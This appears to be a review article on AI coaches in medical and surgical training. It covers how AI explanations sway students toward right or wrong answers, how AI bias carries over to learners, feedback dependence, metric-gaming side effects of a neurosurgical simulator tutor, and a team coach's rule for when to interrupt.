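By this calculation, explanations would improve students' answers on average if the AI were right more than about 44% of the time. This assumes that the two effects stay constant as the AI's accuracy changes, but students who often saw an AI fail might start to discount its explanations.

The calculation also gives lost and gained points equal weight. If each lost point did three times as much harm as a gained point did good, the break-even accuracy would be 14.7 / 21, or 70%, only just below GPT-4o's actual accuracy. The 44% figure applies only to adding an explanation to advice that students will see anyway, so an AI with 45% accuracy would not necessarily be a useful adviser. Wrong advice did serious damage even without an explanation, especially to students who had started with the right answer.

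| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations mostly helped students who had the wrong answer, by persuading them to accept good advice, and mostly harmed students who had the right answer, by talking them out of it. The average gain of 3.3 points therefore combines a large gain on the first group of decisions with a large loss on the second.

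Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model of how students update their beliefs. GPT-4o writes an explanation to fit its own recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. They therefore assume that explanations for wrong advice are as persuasive on average as those for right advice, and that students treat a persuasive explanation as evidence that the advice is right. GPT-4o is right 73% of the time, so a student with no idea of the answer, who puts 20% on each of the five medicines, should move to 73% on its recommendation. The students could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but explanations raised their trust in both. When GPT-4o was right, students changed their answers as if it were 88% accurate with explanations and 84% accurate without them. When it was wrong, the figures were 79% and 76%.

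Showing the AI's uncertainty did not stop explanations from misleading students when the AI was wrong. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and by 3.1 points without them. The two drops differ by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so the difference could easily be chance, although Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make misleading explanations more harmful. After a wrong explanation, students who saw probabilities were still more accurate than those who did not, at 11.6% against 7.3%.

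### Beginners and misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a worse result with less experienced students. They randomly divided 111 medical students who had not yet started their main hospital placements into three equal groups. Each group answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw only correct ones, and one saw only plausible but misleading ones, which often started from true statements and reached a false conclusion.

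According to Solan's (2026) news report *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, the students got 21% of the questions right without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. The gain from correct explanations was not statistically significant. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. With misleading explanations, students were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

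If we take these estimates at face value, explanations add 2 points when the AI is right and subtract 12 when it is wrong. The AI would then have to be right about 86% of the time for explanations to do no harm on average, almost twice the break-even accuracy in Khanna's experiment. If the true gain were zero, the AI would have to be right every time.

The small gain is puzzling. In the misleading group, 91% of answers were wrong, and 70% of those were the option that the explanation promoted, so students chose the promoted option about 64% of the time. If students had followed correct explanations equally often, the group given correct explanations would have scored far above 23%. The commentary *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes the correct explanations as rigorously verified and medically accurate, so mistakes in them cannot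 be the reason. They may have pointed to an answer less directly, or the questions may have been too hard for these students, who without explanations scored about what they would have by guessing among five options. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that misleading explanations harm beginners than that correct ones fail to help them. The harm could also be smaller with a real coach, whose explanations are a mixture of right, wrong and partly right.

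Beginners may not know afterwards whether an AI helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not reliably whether the change had helped. The students had attended a lecture on the limitations of AI beforehand.

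### The radiology experiment

A third experiment suggests the opposite. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 radiologists in the United States who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, which gave 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

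Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI, 7.2 points above the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 9.7 points above the group that saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

The support for that conclusion depends on what the step-by-step reasoning is compared with. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 63 to 80% of the time when it came first in a list of five. But they followed a wrong diagnosis only 25 to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation, so the experiment gives no clear sign that adding the reasoning helped them reject errors. The evidence on this point is also limited because GPT-4's step-by-step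 diagnoses were wrong for only four of the 20 patients.

Part of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The step-by-step group still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were correct or all three were wrong, though this also removed the cases in which the format could matter most. Step-by-step explanations seem to have done radiologists no harm and may have helped them, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the explanation from that of the quality of the diagnosis.

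### Expertise, format and task

Expertise is the most obvious difference between the radiologists and the students. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested its effect by asking people with different levels of training to diagnose skin conditions from images. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the AI must be right more than about 62% of the time for the explanations to improve laypeople's average accuracy. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, and this resistance increased with clinical experience.

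However, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had the harder task of listing possible skin diseases. Comparing physicians with medical students is more informative because both did the same task. This comparison suggests that an explanation is less dangerous to someone who has seen enough cases to recognize when the reasoning doesn't fit. Similarly, in the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions harmed inexperienced radiologists most.

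Expertise does not fully explain which format works best, and there may be no single best format even for experienced physicians. The clinicians in the skin study did best with the AI's prediction alone, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, whereas the radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages physicians from considering a sixth. A single line of reasoning leaves them free to consider other diagnoses if a step seems wrong.

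The timing of an explanation may matter too. In the skin study, people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. But forming a judgement first did not fully protect students in Khanna's experiment. Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and explanations still led students to abandon right answers.

Whether a person can check an explanation also depends on the task. If an AI supports its diagnosis by describing a mass near the eye, a radiologist can look for the mass on the scan, but a student choosing between two drugs has to know the treatment guidelines, which are not part of the case. This may be one reason the radiologists coped better with wrong advice, although no experiment here compared the two tasks among people with the same expertise. It also fits the programming course, where students could compare their answers with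 model answers, but those with a weak grasp of the code could not see how the two differed.

### Advice on a case and coaching

These medical experiments tested AI as a decision aid. They measured how people answered a case after seeing the AI's advice on that same case, so the net gain of 3.3 points and the break-even accuracy of 44% do not apply directly to coaching.

The benefits and harms could each be larger or smaller in coaching than in the experiments. A student who accepts a correct recommendation gets the case right, even if they ignore the explanation and learn nothing. A good explanation could also teach a principle that helps with many later patients, which the experiments would miss. A wrong explanation can likewise cause one wrong answer or teach a false rule. In Khanna's experiment, an explanation that misapplied a rule about blood fats would count against the student once,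 but a student who believed it might make the same mistake with every similar patient. Testing students without the AI could show whether such errors persist.

Many coaches also differ from a medical adviser in that they respond to an answer the trainee has already given instead of proposing one. When a coach wrongly rejects a correct answer, an explanation could make the error easier to challenge, because the trainee can compare the coach's reasons with their own. An explanation may help less when the coach wrongly accepts an answer, since many students in the Illinois course skimmed or skipped the model answers once the grader had marked their own answers right.

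## Do wrong lessons last after the coach is gone?

Long before AI coaches existed, psychologists tested whether false feedback on a physical skill leaves errors that last after the feedback stops.

### False feedback on a timing task

Buekers, Magill and Hall (1992) had people practise hitting a target at the moment a run of lights reached the end of a track. Learners can see whether they were early or late in this task without being told. One group received correct results after each of 75 attempts, and another received none. A third group was told that every attempt came 100 milliseconds later than it had. A fourth received correct results for 50 attempts and then false ones for 25. Both misled groups began to respond too early, following the false results over what they saw. They still responded too early in tests without feedback one day and one week later.

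More practice with correct results beforehand did not prevent this. In a later experiment with 40 participants, van Loon, Buekers and colleagues (1998) gave one group correct results for 100 attempts, then results that were wrong by 100 milliseconds for another 50. Movement analysis showed that this group changed the timing of the stroke itself to fit the false results.

These learners had better information but ignored it. A tenth of a second is hard to judge by eye, which may be why they trusted the exact number they were given. Beginners who are unsure may trust an AI coach over their own judgment for the same reason.

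### Medical students and a biased AI

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also keep making an AI's mistakes. They showed 86 first- and third-year medical students images of invented tissue, each made of 2,500 dark and light cells, and asked whether the patient had a fictitious disease. For some students, more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the others it was the reverse. Everyone practised their rule on 12 images and had to pass before going on.

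The students then classified 60 images. Half the students worked alone, while the other half saw a "positive" or "negative" label from a simulated AI above each image. The AI was wrong on all ten images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right on the other 50. None of those ten were among the first ten images, so the AI did not lose the students' trust at the start. Students never learned whether their answers were right. Immediately afterwards, everyone classified 25 new images without the AI. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no right answer for them.

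Students using the AI misclassified 35% of the images it got wrong, compared with 1% for students who worked alone. After the AI was removed, the students who had used it still misclassified 26% of such images, again compared with 1%. About three quarters of the increase in errors therefore remained. This lasting effect is bias transmission, which differs from automation bias because the students no longer had any suggestions to follow.

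The error also spread to images the AI had never labelled. Students who had used the AI put 76% of the half-and-half images in the category the AI's mistake favoured, compared with 39% for the other students. Vicente and colleagues call this bias generalization.

The AI also left a small benefit. On all other images, its former users made almost no errors in the second phase, while the students who had always worked alone made errors on 2%. Whether this gain outweighs the harm depends on how often the problem cases come up. If they make up a share *q* of later cases, the two effects cancel out when

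0.25 × *q* = 0.02 × (1 − *q*), so *q* ≈ 0.07.

If more than about 7% of later cases were of the kind the AI got wrong, its former users would be less accurate overall than students who had never used it. Such cases made up 17% of the practice set. The 7% is rough because the published error rates are rounded and the students who worked alone made so few errors that even a perfect AI could hardly have helped them.

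The students who repeated the AI's error most often also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate.

### A learned rule or a slow return of attention

The experiment built on three earlier ones in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), which used the same kind of images. Two of the three included a phase after the AI was gone. In one of these, half of the 197 participants began with the AI and then worked alone, while the other half did the reverse. Those who began alone misclassified 7% of the critical images, then 37% once they had the AI, so their own successful practice did not protect them. Those who began with the AI misclassified 37% with it and 33% without it, a drop small enough to be chance. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, but knowing it was sometimes wrong evidently was not enough for them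 to tell when.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found the effect again with an AI that was always wrong on the opposite kind of image, those with 60% dark cells. The table shows participants' errors on the images the AI got wrong in each experiment.

| Experiment | AI users, AI present | AI users, AI gone | People working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
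| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |

In 2023, Vicente and Matute offered two explanations. People who had let the AI do the work might need time to start looking carefully again, or they might have learned a new rule from its labels. Inattention alone should produce mistakes on all the hard images, but in the second 2023 experiment, former AI users misclassified only 2% of the images with 60% dark cells, which are about as hard as those with 40%. Their answers on the ambiguous images also suggest a learned rule, since they leaned towards the AI's mistake.

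The new rule may be simple. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that one shifted threshold could explain both the harm and the gain among the medical students. For example, a student might take mostly dark cells to mean disease.

1. The correct threshold is 50% dark cells.
2. The AI calls images with 40% dark cells positive and those with 30% negative, as if the threshold were about 35%.
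3. A student who adopts this threshold misclassifies the 40% images and calls the half-and-half images positive.
4. The same student makes fewer slips on the 60% images, because these now lie further from the threshold.

If this account is right, former AI users should also misclassify more of the images just beyond the ones the AI got wrong, even though the AI labelled these nearby images correctly. The published error rates are consistent with this. In the 2026 experiment, where the threshold would have moved up towards 65%, unwarned former users misclassified 4% of the images with 70% dark cells, while people who had worked alone misclassified none. On images with 40% dark cells, the former users made fewer errors (6%, compared with 13%). These differences are small, and the experiment was not designed to test them.

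A coach's mistakes can therefore do damage beyond the cases the coach gets wrong. An audit that counted only the AI's errors would have missed the damage on the half-and-half images, because the AI never gave advice on them.

### Warnings

In the 2026 experiments, some participants first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. In the second experiment, with 198 adults, those who had read it later misclassified about 14% of the critical images on their own, compared with about 28% for those who had not.

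In the third experiment, warned participants followed the AI's wrong labels almost as often as unwarned ones (32% against 35%), but afterwards they misclassified 15% of the critical images, compared with 24% for the unwarned group. That difference was not statistically significant, although the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. Information about the AI's errors did not detectably reduce the spread of those errors to half-and-half images in either of the first two experiments.

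### An easy task and a hard one

Almost anyone can do the tissue task unaided, so there is little reason to use an AI for it. Vicente and colleagues argue that the harm could be greater in complex work, where mistakes are harder to spot. But people also have more to gain from an AI when the work is hard.

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found such a gain with a real AI and real patients. At a teaching hospital in China, 336 medical trainees attended a lecture on diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans, then a 25-minute workshop covering ten cases. In half of the workshops, an AI outlined the suspicious spot, gave the probability of cancer and listed seven measurements. The trainees then diagnosed 30 new scans. Among those who diagnosed them without the AI, accuracy was 71% after an AI-assisted workshop and 68% after an ordinary one. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%),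 the same accuracy as the simulated AI in the tissue experiment.

So an AI with that accuracy can leave trainees slightly better or much worse on some cases. One likely reason for the difference is that people had more room to improve on the scans, since those working alone were right on about two thirds of the scans but on nearly all of the tissue images. The hospital trainees also had an instructor, and the researchers told those who received AI help that it was not always correct. The simulated AI was wrong on every case of one kind and no others, which is the easiest pattern of error to learn.

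Trainees can score higher on average after training with an AI and still pick up some of its errors. He and colleagues looked for shared mistakes by simulating majority votes among groups of three trainees. Groups trained with the AI were right 73.3% of the time, compared with the 79.7% expected if their members' errors had been independent. Groups trained without it were right 70.5% of the time, compared with an expected 75.6%. The slightly larger shortfall with the AI, 6.4 points against 5.1, suggests that training with the same AI made the trainees' remaining errors overlap a little more.

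Nearly all the direct evidence for bias transmission here comes from one small circle of researchers using the same images, although Vicente and colleagues cite similar results by Glickman and Sharot with other tasks. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no sign of it. Before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters' typical errors strongly resembled those of language models (a correlation of 0.87), but afterwards they did not (−0.28). The earlier resemblance may have arisen because the models picked up human biases from their training data. The result is weak evidence against transmission, because the mix of questions may have changed over the same period and the study did not control who used AI.

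### Delay and correction

In the tissue experiments, participants worked without the AI immediately after working with it, so the results show only that a false rule can persist for minutes. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a longer gap. In the timing experiment, the effect of false feedback lasted a week, but the task involved a movement rather than a judgement.

An experiment by Corbett and Tangen, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, began with 375 people who firmly believed a misconception about psychology and followed them for two months. One group discussed the misconception with an AI that argued against it, another read an accurate textbook passage, and a third chatted with an AI about something neutral. On a 100-point scale, belief was 37 points lower after the corrective dialogue than after the neutral chat. The gap was 30 points after ten days and 21 after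 two months. More than half of the narrowing came from the neutral group, whose belief fell without any correction. Belief rose by only 6 points in the group that the AI had corrected.

One conversation with an AI can therefore change people's beliefs for months. The AI in this experiment taught the truth, so the result does not show that a false lesson would last as long. But it suggests that some of a false lesson is likely to return after a teacher corrects it once.

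Most trainees get some correction from teachers, exams or the outcome of their work, but participants in the tissue experiments got none. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a related experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which some participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Later, without the AI, they scored 56% on cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic sign, compared with 48% for those who had received only the AI's advice. But they did worse on cases that followed the known rules (74% compared with 78%), and overall accuracy was about the same. All the hidden-sign cases were positive, so feedback may simply have made people more likely to answer "positive".

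It is not yet known whether trainees still form a false rule when a teacher promptly corrects the mistake. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) covers this arrangement, in which a source other than the AI gives a correct explanation after each of the AI's claims. It proposes that trainees who know an assistant is fallible check it more and so learn more, but notes that existing research does not yet establish how this would carry over to later tests.

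### Dependence on feedback

Trainees can also perform badly on their own after training with a coach that never made a mistake. According to the guidance hypothesis, feedback steers learners to the right response during practice, but they start to depend on it if it comes too often. *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* adds that feedback that is too easy to use can have the same effect. Learners then pay less attention to what they see and feel, and do not learn to detect their own errors.

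Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, studied how feedback during practice affects later performance without it. The research was for the US Army, which needs soldiers to shoot well when nobody is there to report each hit. In one experiment, students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 550 milliseconds. Some were told their time after each of 102 attempts, others after every third attempt. Those told every time improved faster during practice. Two days later, when nobody was told their times, the group that had received less feedback tended to be more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. From all their experiments, Schmidt and Shapiro concluded that giving less feedback, or a summary after a set of attempts, worsened performance during practice but improved it later.

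Later studies disagree about how much feedback is best. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* compared feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% of attempts at a balancing task, and only the 67% group had improved when tested later. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) concluded that more feedback was better for people learning an arm movement with sounds as feedback. The best amount probably depends on the task and on what the feedback contains.

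Something similar can happen with AI help on mental tasks. In the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension with an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

Dependence and bias transmission leave different patterns of errors. Dependence should lower performance across the whole skill, including cases where the coach was right. The medical students did slightly better than the comparison group on those cases, so dependence cannot explain their results. Giving feedback less often, or withdrawing it gradually, may reduce dependence but does not correct a false rule. Giving the coach back would restore a dependent trainee's performance, but it would confirm any mistake the trainee had learned from the coach.

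## Can accurate feedback teach the wrong thing?

A coach can mislead trainees even if all its measurements are right. Suppose a writing coach counts grammatical mistakes and never miscounts. A pupil can lower the count by writing only short, simple sentences, so the feedback becomes more favorable while the essays get worse. Greater accuracy would not fix this, because the coach's goal is to reduce mistakes, which is only part of good writing.

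The Virtual Operative Assistant, the tutor for simulated brain-tumour surgery, shows how this can happen in practice.

### How an algorithm chose the goals

The simulator's recordings yield 270 measures of each operation, far too many to teach. To narrow them down, Mirchi and colleagues used an algorithm that added and removed measures, checking each time how well the remaining set separated skilled participants from novices. It kept four. The tutor expresses each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average of the 50 participants, then combines them:

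score = constant − 1.49 × distance between instrument tips − 0.60 × greatest force − 0.51 × bleeding rate − 0.27 × acceleration

A positive score means "skilled". Because all four weights are negative, lowering any of the four measures always raises the score, however low that measure already is. A student who held the two instruments close together and touched nothing would probably count as skilled without removing any of the tumour. Mirchi and colleagues warned more generally that such a platform might only show users how to "cheat" the algorithm.

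A measure that distinguishes experts from novices is not necessarily a good training target for novices. An experienced surgeon may cause little bleeding because they know where the blood vessels are and how the tissue will behave, but a student without that knowledge can cause equally little bleeding by cutting less.

The selection method can also leave out important parts of the skill. Suppose skilled surgeons are both steadier and faster than novices. If steadiness alone is enough to identify them, the algorithm drops speed because it adds no accuracy. This does no harm when the program only classifies people, because steadiness and speed normally go together. But students who practise only steadiness can become steady and slow, and then steadiness is no longer a reliable sign of skill. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once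 people treat it as a target.

Experts did have some say in the goals. The algorithm gave the distance between the instrument tips more than twice the weight of any other measure, but the neurosurgeons Mirchi and colleagues consulted considered safety more important. The tutor therefore teaches force and bleeding first, and students must reach the required level on both before moving on to the two movement goals.

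### The original trial

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial outlined earlier, in which 70 medical students practised with feedback from the AI tutor, a remote human instructor or nobody. A second AI program scored each operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). In the last practice operation, the tutor's students averaged 0.14, the instructors' students −0.62 and the students without feedback −0.56. Human experts then watched videos of the final, more realistic operation without knowing how each student had trained. They saw much smaller differences, which were not statistically significant. Their ratings out of 7 averaged 4.63 for the tutor's students, 4.40 for the instructors' students and 3.86 for those without feedback.

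The difference in scoring methods may explain part of this contrast. The scoring program used 16 measures, including the four that the tutor taught, while the human raters used categories that the instructors had taught. The researchers acknowledge that each method could therefore favour a different group.

### What else the tutor changed

In 2023, Fazlollahi and colleagues reanalyzed the recordings of the 46 students who had received either the tutor's feedback or none. They compared each student's first and fifth practice operations on 180 of the 270 measures, leaving out the 90 that covered suctioning blood. They used the performance of 14 neurosurgeons on the same operation as the expert benchmark, and expected any side effects of the tutor to bring students closer to it.

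In the taught group, 62 measures changed significantly. Ten of these also changed in the untaught group, so 52 changed only in the taught group. Only some of these 52 changes were improvements. The table shows how much lower the taught students finished than the untaught ones, as a share of the surgeons' average. The surgeons' range is their average plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Measure | How much lower the taught group was | Taught group's final level |
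|---|---|---|
| Damage to healthy tissue | 76% | Within the surgeons' range |
| Greatest distance between instruments | 97% | Within the surgeons' range |
| Changes in force, non-dominant hand | 46% | Below the surgeons' range |
| Speed of dominant hand | 48% | Below the surgeons' range |
| Acceleration of dominant hand | 35% | Below the surgeons' range |
| Rate of tumour removal | 32% | Below the surgeons' range |

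The students taught by the tutor were gentler and more careful, but they moved their dominant hand, which holds the instrument that removes the tumour, too slowly. The tutor gave no direct feedback on that hand's speed, and its goals for force and acceleration applied only to the other hand. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that the brain may transfer training from one hand to the other. Another, simpler reason may be that a student who keeps one hand calm and the instrument tips close together cannot move the other hand far or fast.

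The untaught students got faster at removing the tumour with practice, while the taught students showed no significant gain in speed, though they did not clearly get slower either. The tutor may therefore have held back an improvement that practice alone would have brought. But the untaught students also damaged more healthy tissue as they got faster, so the tutor seems to have shifted its students towards care at the expense of speed.

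This trade-off may be good for a beginner. The surgeons had a median of 12.5 years in practice, and Fazlollahi and colleagues do not settle whether slow, careful work is a realistic first stage for students or delays their mastery. But speed mattered in the exercise, because students had five minutes to remove the whole tumour and would leave some of it behind if they worked too slowly.

The wording of the feedback may have contributed. Fazlollahi and colleagues note that telling students after each attempt to use less force or acceleration is likely to reduce both throughout the next operation. A surgeon may need to be gentle near healthy tissue but can move faster in the middle of a tumour, and feedback based on one figure for the whole operation cannot teach that difference.

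### Could chance explain the changes?

Fazlollahi and colleagues tested 180 measures without adjusting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about nine measures in each group would appear to change by chance. The ten shared changes in the untaught group are close to that number, while the 62 in the taught group are far above it.

However, some of the 62 changes reflect the same effect. Half of the measures cover the whole operation and the other half cover only the time spent removing tumour, so a slowdown in one hand can be counted several times. This overlap does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to occur together, so a count well above the expected nine is more likely than it would be with independent measures.

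Another weakness of the figure of 52 is that it includes any measure that changed significantly in the taught group but not in the untaught group, even if the groups barely differed. A measure could just pass the significance threshold in one group and just miss it in the other. Applied strictly, this rule would also exclude two of the most important results. Damage to healthy tissue changed significantly in both groups, in opposite directions, and tumour removal changed significantly only in the untaught group.

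Direct comparisons of the two groups after training, like those in the table, are better evidence, particularly since the original trial assigned the students at random. A strict correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.03%. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the slower hand movement and slower tumour removal would meet this threshold, but the reduction in tissue damage would not. Human raters' scores do support that reduction, though. In the 2022 trial, the taught students scored 1.17 points out of 7 higher than the untaught ones for respect for tissue.

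The same raters also gave the taught students 1.35 points more for economy of movement, which seems to conflict with the slower hand and less efficient tumour removal. This may be because the raters judged the later, more realistic operation, which had a 13-minute limit, while the simulator's figures come from the practice task. Economy of movement also differs from speed, since a hand can move slowly without wasting motion. Experts tend to have both qualities. In a 2008 experiment by Judkins and colleagues, described in *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills*, experts moved their instruments faster and over a shorter distance than novices did.

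Fazlollahi and colleagues conclude from the mismatch that separate measures do not capture how the parts of a skill work together. The students' slower hand movements show that a coach can move trainees away from the expert level on something it was not meant to teach, but on this view they do not prove that the tutor made the students worse surgeons overall.

### A newer tutor

The McGill group's next tutor avoids some of these problems. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks the student's work every 0.2 seconds and speaks when a measure stays too far from the expert level for at least a second. It can tell a student to use either more or less force with the non-dominant hand, so doing less is not always better. It also responds to what the student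 is doing at that moment rather than to one figure for the whole operation.

In a trial with 97 medical students, those taught by this program scored 0.33 higher in the last practice operation than those with an instructor beside them, on the same scale from −1 to 1. On the realistic operation, the two groups scored −0.23 and −0.26, a difference that could be due to chance. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that showing a benefit on this harder task may take more practice or a larger trial. They also consider it possible, though less likely, that the practised skill does not carry over to it.

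The newer tutor still leaves out an important part of the goal, which is to remove enough of the tumour. According to Yilmaz and colleagues, trainees may use their instruments correctly without achieving this, and both the AI score and the human ratings focus more on instrument handling than on the result of the operation. The trial therefore does not show whether the newer tutor also slows tumour removal.

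Human teachers can cause similar side effects. Students with an instructor pressed harder with the non-dominant hand than they had at the start, which took them further from the expert level. Their risk of injuring healthy tissue also rose. The instructors could see the instruments but had little information about force, so they could not correct it. An AI coach can likewise neglect whatever its designers left out of its goals.

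Human ratings are also an imperfect check. In the 2024 trial, the two blinded raters agreed on exact scores hardly more often than chance would predict, although their rankings of the students were weakly related. The correlation between the AI score and the average human rating was 0.22, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. That is weak support for Yilmaz and colleagues' suggestion that the two may be interchangeable.

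### What later reviews leave out

Many studies in this field show only that a measure separates experts from novices. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found good evidence for this but little on whether the measures predict later performance. Most of the studies covered a single session and did not test what trainees retained. In *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026) excluded 25 studies from their pooled analysis because those studies developed or checked an assessment tool without comparing AI teaching with human teaching.

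Hanna and colleagues could pool four studies, with 268 participants in total. AI tutoring raised human ratings by 0.20 points compared with expert instruction, a small gain based on low-certainty evidence, and made no significant difference to the AI score. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference on either scale. Only two of its three trials reported the AI score, and their results were in opposite directions.

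Both reviews measured surgical skill with these two scales, and neither pooled results on how much tumour students removed. Combining more such trials would estimate the same scores more precisely, but it would not reveal a loss in a skill that the scores barely cover.

### Choosing and checking the goals

Fazlollahi and colleagues conclude that experts should weigh the gains and losses before a school adopts an AI-designed curriculum. For a surgical tutor, those experts would have to decide how much slower a beginner can work for the sake of safety. An algorithm can't decide this by sorting experts from novices. McGill University's *Assessing unintended consequences in AI-based neurosurgical training* reports that Fazlollahi thinks the same problem could arise in aviation, military training and construction, though the study tested only surgery.

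Reviewing the goals in advance is not enough. Neurosurgeons had helped put the four goals in order, and each goal looks sensible on its own. Researchers found the slower hand movements only when they measured skills that the tutor did not teach. A pilot of any coach should measure such skills too, along with the final result of the task, such as how much tumour remains or how good the whole essay is. These measurements should not come only from the coach's own scoring system. The main results did in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025), a trial that combined AI data with human teaching.

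Even a well-chosen measure can mean different things in different cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* gives the example of a program that correctly flags an instrument for travelling too far. The trainee may have used poor technique, had no shorter route because of the patient's anatomy, or adapted sensibly to a problem. The review argues that a mentor should go through these moments with the trainee and decide which explanation fits.

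## When should a team's AI coach speak, and what does a wrong prompt cost?

A mentor can go over a flagged moment with a surgeon after the operation, but a coach that advises a team during a task has to decide within moments whether to interrupt, and nobody checks the decision first. Socratic, the coach for pairs mentioned at the start, decides by a formula, so readers can trace how a wrong prompt arises.

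### How Socratic decides

Seo and colleagues tested Socratic on two computer tasks. In Movers, two partners carry three heavy boxes to a truck. Both must lift each box together, but each sees only the nearby area and they cannot talk, so one may wait at the first box while the other waits at the second. Their score is 150 minus the number of steps they take. In Flood, a police car and a fire engine have 30 steps to rescue seven people. Either vehicle alone can rescue the one person at the city hall or the two at a campsite, but both must repair the same bridge to reach the four at a shopping mall.

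Socratic has a view of the whole map, but it has no direct information about each partner's intent, meaning the box or site they plan to go to next. It works in five steps:

1. Before the task, it learns a model of how people behave. Forty people played each task four times, clicked on their destination as they went and corrected the record in a replay afterwards. From their moves and 30% of these labels, the program learned how a person with a given intent tends to move and when intents change.
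2. During the task, it compares each partner's moves with the model and picks the intent that explains them best.
3. It estimates the team's return, the points the team will earn from now on, if both partners act on those intents.
4. It looks for the combination of intents with the highest return, which is the best shared plan.
5. It speaks if the best plan is better by a large enough margin.

The rule for the last step is:

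return under the best plan − return under the inferred intents > *c* + *δ*

Here *c* is the penalty for interrupting, and *δ* is a threshold that keeps the coach from speaking up about small gains. In Movers, *c* was 1 point, because a player loses a step by stopping to read, and *δ* was 5.

Suppose Alice seems to be walking to box 1 and Rob to box 2. The model predicts that they will need 45 more steps if they carry on, but 35 if both go to box 1. Each step loses the team a point, so the gap is 10 points (ignoring the formula's discount on later points). This is above the threshold of 6, so Socratic pauses the game, circles box 1 and recommends it. The player must click a button to continue but can ignore the advice. If the gap were only 4 points, Socratic would stay silent and the pair would take the four extra steps.

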